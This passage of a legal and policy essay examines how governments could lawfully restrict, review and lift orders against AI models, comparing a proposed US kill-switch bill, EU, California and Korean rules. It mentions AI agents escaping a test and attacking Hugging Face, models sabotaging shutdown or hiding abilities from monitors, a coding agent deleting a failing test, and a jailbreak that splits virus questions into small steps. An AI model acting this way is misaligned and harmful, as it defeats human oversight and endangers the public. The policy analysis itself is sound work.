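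When evidence must stay secret, security-cleared advocates can help. Since 1997 the United Kingdom has used "special advocates", lawyers who see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the person affected. After seeing it, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission, so they might not learn of an innocent explanation. Britain's highest court ruled in 2009 that people subject to strict terrorism controls must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

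A developer should get at least that much. An advocate in an AI case would also need a technical expert with a security clearance, since a lawyer alone might not notice that a test was badly designed.

### Reasons, equal treatment and compensation

Most other safeguards depend on the regulator giving written reasons. It should state what triggered the restriction, the facts it has established, the harm it expects and the milder measures it has rejected. If the regulator has to write these down within hours, it may notice a weak argument before a court does. Publishing the reasons also lets other developers check their models for the same flaw, though the regulator may have to withhold details that would help attackers.

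The regulator should include results from comparable models in its reasons for a restriction. It could define these as models that perform about as well on the relevant test, and run the reported jailbreak on each of them. If the jailbreak works on several, the regulator should restrict them all or explain why it is treating them differently. For example, one developer might have millions more users or might have refused to fix the problem. Requiring this comparison would make it much harder to single out a company over a political grudge.

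Compensation is more difficult, because a developer restricted because of a false alarm would probably get nothing unless a statute provided for it. The Chicago warehouse could sue the inspectors, but officials today are usually immune from such suits. Claims that a temporary restriction amounts to taking property seldom succeed either. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment.

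Compensating a developer in full could cost billions of dollars and might deter a regulator from stopping a dangerous model. Without compensation, the regulator bears none of the cost of its mistakes, and developers have another reason to hide bad test results. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds it destroys to contain avian flu, but generally not for birds that have already died of the disease, which gives farmers a reason to report an outbreak quickly.

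Under German police law, a person who reasonably appeared dangerous but turns out to be harmless may be entitled to compensation for a police intervention, provided that they were not responsible for the misleading appearance. An AI law could adopt a similar rule and pay a capped share of a developer's documented losses if the regulator's factual finding proved wrong and the developer had cooperated. The finding should be judged by whether the jailbreak worked as alleged, because nobody can establish whether a disaster would have happened.

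The same issue arises when private groups ask for an injunction. Plaintiffs who win a preliminary injunction normally must post security to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves unjustified. Four nonprofits could not cover the losses from freezing five frontier developers. A judge might require only a small sum because the nonprofits are acting in the public interest, but then the developers would bear nearly all the losses from a wrongful injunction.

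### A proposed timetable for an interim order

The following timetable is a proposal, not existing law. It assumes that someone has reported a serious jailbreak in a model already on the market, and that a technical regulator has the power to act.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 hours before the order | The regulator reproduces the jailbreak, shows it to the developer and asks for a fix. It may skip this step if an attack is under way or a warning would defeat the order |
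| Hour 0 | The head of the regulator orders the mildest measure that would work, for at most 72 hours, on reasonable suspicion. A duty judge receives a copy |
| Hour 12 | The developer receives written reasons and all the evidence that is not secret |
| Hour 24 | The regulator finishes running the same test on comparable models. It restricts those that fail or explains why not |
| Hour 48 | The developer replies in writing and may propose a narrower measure. A cleared advocate responds to any secret evidence |
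| Hour 72 | The order lapses unless two-thirds of the regulator's board, voting without its head, find that the facts are more likely true than not |
| Day 7 | A judge hears both sides in person and rules within two days |
| Day 21 | The order ends unless at least four of five judges find clear and convincing evidence for extending it |
| After the order ends | The regulator publishes a report, and the developer may claim compensation |

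More people must agree, and on stronger evidence, as the emergency becomes less of an excuse. The judge on day 7 would review the facts, the choice of measure and the treatment of rival models, but would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The timetable would also need rules on expiry and reopening.

The timetable depends on having testers available at night and on weekends, which costs money even when nothing happens. It could also let a company disrupt a competitor for three days by reporting a false jailbreak. The tests before the order should catch most false reports, and the law could penalize anyone who knowingly made one. If the regulator's staff could not reproduce a reported jailbreak within six hours, they would have to decide whether the report was credible enough to act on anyway, and they would sometimes be wrong.

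Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Under this timetable, officials would have sent their reasons by early Saturday morning and finished testing GPT-5.5 and other rival models by Saturday evening. If those models had given the same help as Fable, the regulator would have had to restrict them too, justify the difference in writing, or let Fable back online. Without a board vote, the order would have lapsed on Monday afternoon, whereas the actual order remained in force for 18 days.

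## When and how should a restriction end?

A restriction on an AI model can end because the order expires, because the law behind it expires, or because the developer meets a condition for lifting it. People often confuse these, but they serve different purposes. An expiry date on the order keeps an unjustified restriction from continuing merely because nobody lifted it, though a 72-hour order can still last for years if officials can easily extend it. An expiry date on the law makes legislators reconsider whether officials should have the power at all. A condition for lifting the order lets a developer that has removed the danger have the restriction lifted before either date.

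A government measure can outlast its expiry date if it keeps being renewed, while a measure with no expiry date can end once set conditions are met. From 2006 the US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls under secret court orders that each expired after about 90 days. By July 2013 judges had approved the program 34 times, after hearing only the government's side. The law behind the orders also had an expiry date, but Congress kept postponing it. By contrast, the order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 had no expiry date, but airlines could fly the aircraft again once they had made the repairs the regulator required.

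### Ackerman's escalator

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed making emergency powers harder to renew the longer they last. He was writing about powers used after terrorist attacks, mainly the power to detain suspects without the usual evidence. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of legislators could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need a 60 percent majority, the two after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent.

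Once renewal required 80 percent of the vote, 21 members of a 100-seat senate could end the emergency. Ackerman expected this to restrain the executive from the start, because a president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. If an emergency did lapse, a new one would begin at the majority the old one had reached, and the requirement would come down only gradually, so a government couldn't let an emergency expire and declare it again the next day with a bare majority. The opposition would also control the oversight committees, get immediate access to every document, and lead an inquiry that had to report publicly within a year. Ackerman wrote in the magazine The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details", so the rise in the required majority matters more than the exact percentages.

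In *The Priority of Morality*, the legal scholar David Cole (2004) replied that time limits solve only one of the problems with emergency powers. He pointed out that most of the people detained after September 11, 2001 were free within several months. The main wrong was that officials had held them without evidence, and many such detentions would end before the first supermajority vote. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so it too would have ended before Ackerman's escalator required a 60 percent vote.

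Cole also warned that officials can avoid a demanding procedure by using an older law. In 2001 Congress gave the attorney general a new power to detain foreign terrorism suspects, but limited detention without charge to seven days and provided for review by federal courts. More than two years later he had never used this power, but had detained over 5,000 foreign nationals under existing immigration and criminal laws, which had fewer checks. Officials could just as easily ignore a carefully limited AI law if they could still use export controls.

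Cole also objects that a danger may continue after legislators stop agreeing about it. Ackerman's rule would let 21 percent of legislators end powers that 79 percent still thought necessary, and people may respond to a threat with denial as well as panic. This is a serious problem for AI, because a developer with enough supporters in the legislature could get an order lifted without fixing anything.

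In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge thought Ackerman had left the powers too vague and was too willing to set aside ordinary constitutional law. They predicted that politicians would find it hard not to declare an emergency once the label existed, because few would want to tell the families of a dozen people killed in a shopping mall that the attack wasn't serious enough. After several false alarms, the public might come to see each declaration as an empty political exercise. They also described a sweeping temporary power as "short when it needs to be long", because they thought preventing terrorism depended largely on dull, continuous work such as translating and collating information.

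They are right that testing and monitoring AI models is continuous work, and it should not depend on anyone declaring an emergency. Their objection is weaker against a brief order restricting one model, if ordinary courts can review it under ordinary law.

### Fifty years of annual renewals

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, new emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but the act does almost nothing to make renewal difficult. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933, as Little recounts in an article for History.com. The act ended those four and required Congress to review each new emergency every six months.

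Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote that the president couldn't veto, but the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO. Congress must now pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019, Donald Trump vetoed two resolutions that would have ended his emergency at the Mexican border. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, whereas Ackerman would have required 80 percent of legislators to vote for a long emergency to continue.

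For decades, Congress made little use of its right to review emergencies. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, told a congressional committee that the first reviews took place in 2019. Presidents renewed emergencies by publishing short notices. In the 2024 notice for the September 11 emergency, which the legal website CounselStack reproduces, the president explained the renewal with the words "Because the terrorist threat continues". Zhang (2026) reported the latest renewal this September in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*.

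The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. The oldest still in force dates from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979. Presidents ended many others by revoking them, including those over South Africa in 1991 and Sierra Leone in 2004. Emergencies rarely ended because the yearly renewal deadline passed. One over Russian uranium expired in 2013, but a new one had already replaced it. Another, over Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and the government then renewed it as though it had never lapsed.

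Most of these emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments or groups, and some may be worth keeping for decades. Still, the record shows that a deadline does little to limit a power when the official who uses that power can extend the deadline by signing a notice.

A president can also get around the expiry of a law. The Export Administration Regulations, the probable basis for the June 2026 order against Anthropic, once depended on a statute that Congress repeatedly let lapse. Six times between 1983 and 2001, presidents declared an emergency to keep the regulations in force. After the last lapse, the regulations relied on emergency powers for 17 years, until Congress passed a new export statute in 2018. The Brennan Center's list shows that the president renewed the 2001 emergency again in August 2025.

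Reformers want to reverse the default so that emergencies lapse unless Congress approves them. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would set the deadline at 20 days of legislative business. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) argues that Congress now has an opportunity to start imposing limits. Somin's proposals include short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

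### When the deadline mattered

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept expiry dates for the other two and for a related power added in 2004, then extended all three powers four times between December 2009 and May 2011.

Renewal stopped being routine after June 2013, when former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the phone-records program. A federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorized the program. The three powers lapsed on June 1. Congress restored them the next day but ended the bulk collection, and in March 2020 it let all three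 lapse again.

The expiry date helped the program's critics because they only had to block a bill, which is much easier than passing one. But earlier deadlines had changed little when the public didn't yet know how the government was using the law.

From 2005, British ministers could use control orders to impose curfews, electronic tags and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without trial. Each order lasted up to a year, and the home secretary could renew it. The law behind the orders would also lapse unless Parliament voted each year to continue it. Members could accept or reject the renewal but not amend it. They accepted it every time until a new system replaced control orders in December 2011. Ministers used the orders against 52 men, at least one of them for more than four years.

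Control orders ended after judges limited the length of curfews and the use of secret evidence, and after a new government took office. The replacement law capped restrictions at two years unless the minister had evidence of new terrorism-related activity. This was a stronger safeguard than a yearly vote, because repeating the old allegations was no longer enough to extend a restriction. But in 2021 Parliament raised the cap to five years and lowered the standard of proof.

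Canada's Emergencies Act sets a short time limit on emergency powers and requires an inquiry into their use. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government used it for the first time on February 14, 2022, against truckers and others who had occupied central Ottawa and blocked border crossings to protest Covid rules. Banks froze about 280 accounts. The emergency would have expired after 30 days, and each house of Parliament had to vote on it well before then. The House of Commons approved it by 185 votes to 151 on February 21. The government revoked it two days later, before the Senate had voted.

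The time limit was not the only reason the emergency powers ended, because police had already cleared the Ottawa protest. Ministers also knew that the Emergencies Act required an inquiry. Justice Paul Rouleau heard evidence that autumn and reported in February 2023. He concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold, and accepted that reasonable people could disagree. The government had refused to show him the legal advice it relied on. Ackerman's rule on access to documents would have prevented that refusal.

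In January 2024 a Federal Court judge disagreed with Rouleau, ruling that the declaration was unreasonable and that some of the measures violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that decision in January 2026. These rulings came too late to help anyone whose account the banks had frozen, but they clarified the law for future governments. The inquiry had already made much of the evidence public.

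Renewal was most routine where the people using a power could also renew it, or where legislators voted without learning anything new. Disclosures, adverse court rulings and demands for fresh evidence made renewal less routine. The evidence comes from only a few cases, and other political changes happened at the same time, but it suggests that renewal should depend on new information as well as a date.

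### Sixty days or a repaired aircraft

Environmental and aviation law show how a restriction with a time limit differs from one that lasts until conditions are met. The US Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency issue an emergency order for up to 60 days without first going to court. If the agency sues before then, the order continues for another 14 days or for as long as the judge allows. In May 2021 the agency used this power to shut the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands after it showered nearby homes with oil droplets. The Justice Department sued on July 12, just before the order ran out. The refinery's owner, already in financial trouble, filed for bankruptcy the same day.

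The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for twenty months. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly, including new flight-control software and wiring changes. Pilots also needed new training. Engineers had found further problems during the grounding, and Boeing had predicted an earlier return several times. If the order had expired every sixty days, the agency would have had to renew it ten times or let an unsafe aircraft fly.

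A restriction can end before the cause of the problem is fully explained. The regulator grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents and let it fly that April with a modified battery system. Perez notes that neither the 737 MAX nor the 787 had to stay grounded until the accident investigation finished. Airlines only had to show that they had removed the risk.

A restriction with an expiry date ends unless the regulator justifies renewing it, while a restriction with a condition continues until the developer meets the condition. An expiry date therefore suits a danger that officials have alleged but not yet proved, and a condition suits a proven danger with a known remedy. But a condition is unfair if it is vague or impossible to meet, or if officials can keep adding to it. Some additions are legitimate, as when engineers find another fault in the same aircraft, but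 the regulator should have to prove that each one is needed, to the same standard as the original condition.

### Dangers that do not fade

A fixed time limit alone is poorly suited to many AI dangers. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen can do so just as well the day after the restriction expires. Restricting it may still become less useful over time, if rivals release models that give the same help or vaccine makers prepare for the threat. A renewal hearing is useful for checking such changes, which a condition about the developer's own model would not cover.

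Models also change within weeks, so an order that names one version may not cover its successor, and a developer could escape it by releasing almost the same model under another name. But an order that covers everything the developer makes may restrict models that don't have the flaw. It is better to define the order by what the model can do, such as giving a particular kind of help when a user applies a particular technique. The same test can then determine when to lift the order.

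Published weights cannot be recalled, so the lapse of a bar on publication is much more serious than the lapse of a service's suspension. If the regulator misses the deadline to renew a suspension, it can issue another order the next day, but if it misses the deadline for a publication bar, the developer may publish the weights within the hour. A publication bar should therefore follow the Clean Air Act's rule and stay in force briefly after its expiry date if the regulator asked a court to extend it before that date.

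### A worked example

Suppose testers find that users can get past a model's filters by splitting questions about a dangerous virus into small, innocent-looking steps. Experts judge the resulting help dangerous and find that no public model gives it. The regulator orders the developer to switch off virology answers for everyone except approved laboratories but lets the rest of the model stay online.

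The order includes a published reopening condition, with the details of the technique left out. Independent testers will make 299 attempts to get past a new filter, using the technique and variations of it, and none may succeed. A filter that let through 1 percent of attempts would have only a 5 percent chance of passing:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

This assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would do. A much better filter that let through one attempt in a thousand would still fail the test about a quarter of the time, so the developer should have a right to try again. But with ten tries, the bad filter would have about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once. The regulator should allow a retest only after the developer has made a real change to the filter.

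Even a 1 percent failure rate may be too high if attackers can keep trying, because someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding. The condition therefore also requires the developer to verify users' identities and suspend any account after five blocked attempts, which cuts the chance to about 5 percent.

The developer can ask for the test at any time. The regulator must run it within 48 hours and lift the order within a day of a passing result. Otherwise, the order lasts only as long as the regulator can meet a rising burden of proof. The first three weeks follow the timetable for interim orders, which begins by requiring reasonable suspicion. The table shows what happens after that.

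| Day | Who decides | How sure they must be that the technique works and the help is dangerous | Order then runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Four of five judges | Clear and convincing evidence | Day 81 |
| 81 | All five judges | Beyond reasonable doubt | Day 141 |
| Every 60 days after that | All five judges | Beyond reasonable doubt, using new tests | Day 365 at the latest |

Suppose the developer submits its first filter on day 6, and four of the 299 attempts get past it. On day 15 it submits a redesigned filter, which passes. The order ends by day 18, so the judges never have to consider an extension.

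If the developer can't fix the problem, the regulator has to go back to court. By day 81 it has had almost three months to repeat a test that takes hours, so a high standard of proof is reasonable. This partly answers Cole's objection to Ackerman, because the regulator can still meet a higher standard of proof if the danger lasts, even when political support for the order has collapsed. At each renewal the regulator must also test rival models again. If two of them now give the same help, it must restrict them too or show that the order still prevents enough harm to justify keeping it. If their weights are already public, it probably can't do either, and the order should end even though the model is as dangerous as before.

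To keep a restriction in place after a year, the regulator needs a general rule covering every model with the same ability. A danger that has lasted that long is no longer an emergency, and a permanent order against one company is too easy to abuse. Legislators may not pass the rule in time. The regulator could then suspend a service again if new evidence appeared. But if a developer still wants to publish dangerous weights, the law might have to let judges extend the ban until legislators pass the rule, even though these extensions could also become routine.

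The scheme works best when testers can check the weakness directly. It works less well when officials suspect a model of having hidden goals, because the evidence may never meet the standard for day 81 even if the suspicion is correct. Lowering the standard would let officials restrict a harmless model indefinitely on a suspicion that nobody could disprove. Requiring all developers to contain and monitor models that may have hidden goals would be easier to justify than repeatedly renewing a restriction on one developer.

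When the order ends, an outside inquiry begins within 60 days and reports within a year. The opposition chooses most of its members, and neither the regulator nor the developer can withhold documents from it. The members examine whether the model's help really was dangerous and whether officials treated rival models equally. They might find, for instance, that the model's virus instructions contained an error that made them useless. The order would have been a false alarm, even though everyone had acted reasonably on what they knew.

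These reports would also help legislators decide whether to renew the law itself, which should lapse after about five years. The reports would record how many orders the regulator had issued, how long the orders had lasted and how many had been mistakes. The law should also bar officials from using export controls or other general emergency powers to impose the same kind of restriction. Otherwise, a president could respond to the law's expiry by declaring an emergency, as presidents did each time the export statute lapsed.

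## Do current laws and bills on stopping AI meet these standards?

Very few laws on AI let anyone stop a model, and those that do usually don't specify how the restriction ends. Perez surveyed forty instruments, including statutes, executive orders, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to build in the means of stopping it. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

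Some of the seven have little to do with emergencies. Under California's act, a company that licenses its model to another firm must cancel the license within 96 hours of learning that the firm has disabled the required labels on AI-generated content, but the model keeps running for everyone else. China's 2023 rules are mainly meant to control information, and they let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct violations. Vietnam's law divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also order a suspension or recall.

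Companies' own policies don't fill the gap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a policy under which they would delay or withhold a model in some circumstances, but Perez finds that none of these policies covers stopping a model that is already running.

The survey may understate governments' powers, because Perez included only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. This leaves out export law, which the US government used to take Fable 5 offline.

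### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, with one cosponsor, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would give the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, an emergency power over AI systems. According to Perez, no earlier American proposal would have let a public authority act against an AI system that was already running.

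The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. It covers a company only if the company offers such technology to others through an API or a similar service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not cover a well-funded start-up that uses its model only internally, a government laboratory, or a developer that only publishes weights. The secretary would update these definitions every year and could close some of these gaps.

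Covered companies would have to maintain the means to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. This may be the most useful part of the bill, because when nobody could stop an AI agent in the incidents Perez studied, the reason was usually a lack of technology.

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

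- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm, so many orders under the bill would be preemptive, using past misbehavior as evidence of future danger. The fourth kind is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but doesn't limit the definition to them. A secretary who wanted to act against a particular developer could probably find a covered incident. The order would have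 to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which limits how harsh it can be but not which company receives it.

The trigger is also too narrow. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen and its developer planned to release it anyway, the secretary could do nothing under this bill, because no incident would have occurred. The bill does direct the secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to respond in steps when there is "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident", for example by slowing a model, disabling one function or moving customers to an earlier version. But that standard applies to what companies must be able to do, and the clause on emergency orders doesn't include it. If it did, and if the definition of an incident included a user's misuse of a model, the secretary could order mild measures before anyone was hurt.

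### The bill and the events of summer 2026

The bill would probably not have authorized the June order against Anthropic. The government relied on a jailbreak researchers had demonstrated, which sounds like structured testing, and nobody has shown that the jailbreak caused damage. An official could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but then almost any successful jailbreak would justify an order. The bill also wouldn't have prevented the order. It has no clause making it the only route to a shutdown, so the Commerce Department could still have used export controls.

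The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case. OpenAI disclosed it on July 21, and the bill text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so the drafters probably didn't have it in mind. The agents were taking part in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill's exclusion for testing applied. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, the deliberate search for a system's flaws, as testing "in a controlled environment", and that agents attacking another company had left that environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

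Excluding tests makes sense, because developers should be able to provoke dangerous behavior in a laboratory without risking a shutdown. The exclusion should end once a test affects outside people or systems. Even with that change, an order would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion before OpenAI traced it. OpenAI would also have had another 15 days to report it. The secretary could have required safer testing afterwards.

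### Forty-eight hours to object

The bill doesn't entitle a developer to a hearing before an order is issued or to written reasons for it. The developer has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't respond within five days, the petition fails. If the June order had been issued under this bill, Anthropic would have had to petition by Sunday evening, and the secretary could have rejected the petition by staying silent until Friday.

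The developer also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. This is better than the very limited review available under export law. But the bill doesn't set a deadline for the court to rule or a standard of proof for the secretary's decision. The judges would probably ask only whether that decision was reasonable given the evidence the secretary had collected.

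The bill protects companies better against fines than against shutdowns. The secretary must give a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining it. Fines can reach $20 million for each day a company disobeys an emergency order. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in about $82 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than obeying, though the attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order.

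The bill has some good provisions. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, which keeps the restriction reversible and protects evidence that might show the order was a mistake. The secretary must verify compliance and report to Congress on the incident and the order. But the order has no expiry date and the bill contains no procedure for lifting it, so the secretary could leave it in force indefinitely without ever having to review it.

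Perez reports that the bill was with a House subcommittee in early October. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first. A new version could easily add an expiry date and a reopening condition.

### Voluntary rules from the White House

In Executive Order 14409, signed in early June 2026, President Trump directed officials to design a voluntary scheme with developers. Companies could give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section that sets up the scheme includes a disclaimer that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Commerce Department still used a different law against Anthropic a week later. The order also gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without putting any of them in charge,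 and Perez notes that none of the five was involved in the action against Anthropic.

On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord doesn't mention halting an AI system.

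Formal federal policy is therefore almost entirely voluntary, while the government's power to stop a model comes from laws that don't mention AI. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein's main complaint in June was that the government can already control frontier AI on national-security grounds, but that no consistent set of laws determines when it may do so or what standard it must meet.

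### California's proposals

California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and a similar law takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Perez points out that neither law specifies what the authority should do next or gives it any power to stop the model.

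In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom began a process that could change this. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) created no power to stop a developer or model, but it gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. The agency had to consider whether to require a "kill switch" for frontier models and have an independent organization regularly verify that it worked. It also had to consider placing such organizations inside the laboratories.

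*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) and *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (LAist, 2026), a CalMatters story, describe the recommendations, which appeared on November 18. Under the proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to develop verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency" and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

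Independent testing would give the state much better evidence than it has now, and verified shutdown plans would make a shutdown order more likely to work. A cap on self-improvement that covered every developer would be harder to use against one company than a shutdown order. The shutdown power needs far more detail. The state's summary doesn't define an emergency, name the official who would decide, or mention a hearing or an end date. These details matter a great deal because California has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the executive order, and a governor could in effect turn off a model for users in every country.

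Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the state legislature and the next governor will have to settle these details if they want the power. Voters might also get to decide on a proposed ballot initiative, reviewed by California's Legislative Analyst's Office, that would create a commission to oversee frontier AI companies. The commission could issue emergency orders to address "imminent catastrophic harm" and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a model's capabilities. A commission would probably be harder to use for a political grudge than a governor's office, though that depends on who appoints its members.

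### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models they are built on. National authorities supervise most systems. Under Article 79, if an authority finds that a system breaks the act and presents a risk, it must give the operator at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall the system. If the operator fails to do so, the authority can ban or restrict the system.

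Article 82 of the EU AI Act allows authorities to restrict an AI operator without finding it at fault. When a high-risk system complies with the act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the operator to remove the danger. But "high-risk" in the act mostly refers to uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices, so the article was not written with frontier models in mind.

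For frontier models, the more important powers belong to the European Commission. Under Article 92, its AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, for instance after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The act's term for this is a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

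These powers over systems and models have applied since August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the duties on high-risk systems, but not its own powers over general-purpose models.

The EU's procedure is better than the American bill's in two respects. Officials can obtain their own evidence before they act, and a developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a restriction takes effect. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The Commission can also accept binding commitments from a developer instead of ordering a withdrawal.

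The test for using the power is less satisfactory. The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawing a model doesn't repeat this condition and explicitly requires only that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". The harsher measure should have the clearer standard, but it has the vaguer one. EU courts would probably require solid evidence and proportionality anyway, but a developer can't tell from the article how much evidence would be enough.

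The Commission can also halt only a model's availability on the market. Withdrawing a model from European customers wouldn't stop a dangerous training run or an internal test like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from. The act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop button or a similar procedure", but this is for the staff of the organization using the system. Perez notes that no public authority can order anyone to press the button.

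### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea also lets officials act on a danger that has not yet caused harm. Under Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

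This trigger is much clearer than "an emergency", and it lets an official act before an incident. It is also quite narrow, and would not cover a cyberattack that destroyed only data or money. It probably wouldn't allow a ban on publishing dangerous weights either, since criminals might not use them for months. Requiring the last chance to prevent the harm to be close, rather than the harm itself, would solve this timing problem.

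The rest of the Korean provision lacks detail. Because any agency head can act, several could give conflicting instructions, or each could assume that another would act. The science minister can recommend that companies build in an emergency shutdown mechanism but can't require it under this article, so a developer might respond to a shutdown request by saying that it has no such mechanism. The article doesn't specify who decides whether there is good cause to refuse, or when a shutdown ends. Perez doubts that the power could work in a real emergency.

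A newer Korean act on AI, in force since January 2026, didn't fix this. It lets the minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It mentions an emergency shutdown only in a provision to fund research into how one might work.

### The powers side by side

The table compares these powers with the export controls that the US government used in June. It leaves out the two executive orders because neither creates a power to stop a model.

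| Power | Trigger | Standard of proof | Decider | Hearing | Review | Expiry | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Commerce Department | None required beforehand | Very limited | None published | None published |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident "has occurred" | None stated | Homeland security secretary | Petition within 48 hours of the order | Appeals court, if asked within 60 days | None | None |
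| California's recommendations | "An emergency" | Not in the summary | "The state" | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | A system presents a risk | A finding after an evaluation | National authority | Normally before the measure | National courts | None fixed | No set test |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (withdrawal) | "Necessary and appropriate" | None stated | European Commission | Normally before the measure | EU courts | None fixed | Commitments may avoid an order |
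| South Korea, Article 60 | Imminent harm to life or body | None stated | Head of any central agency | None in the article | None in the article | None | None |

The laws and bills are weakest in the last two columns. Perez found that none of the forty instruments specifies who may authorize a return to service, or on what evidence. This is probably because drafters imagine a system that is obviously out of control, which nobody would be in a hurry to turn back on. But the June order was about a popular product with a disputed flaw, and most of the work was deciding when it was safe enough to return.

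None of these powers requires officials to have stronger evidence for a longer restriction or to test rival models before singling out one company. In the EU, general principles of equal treatment and proportionality might impose similar requirements, but a developer would have to win that argument in court while its model was off the market.

### What critics and developers want

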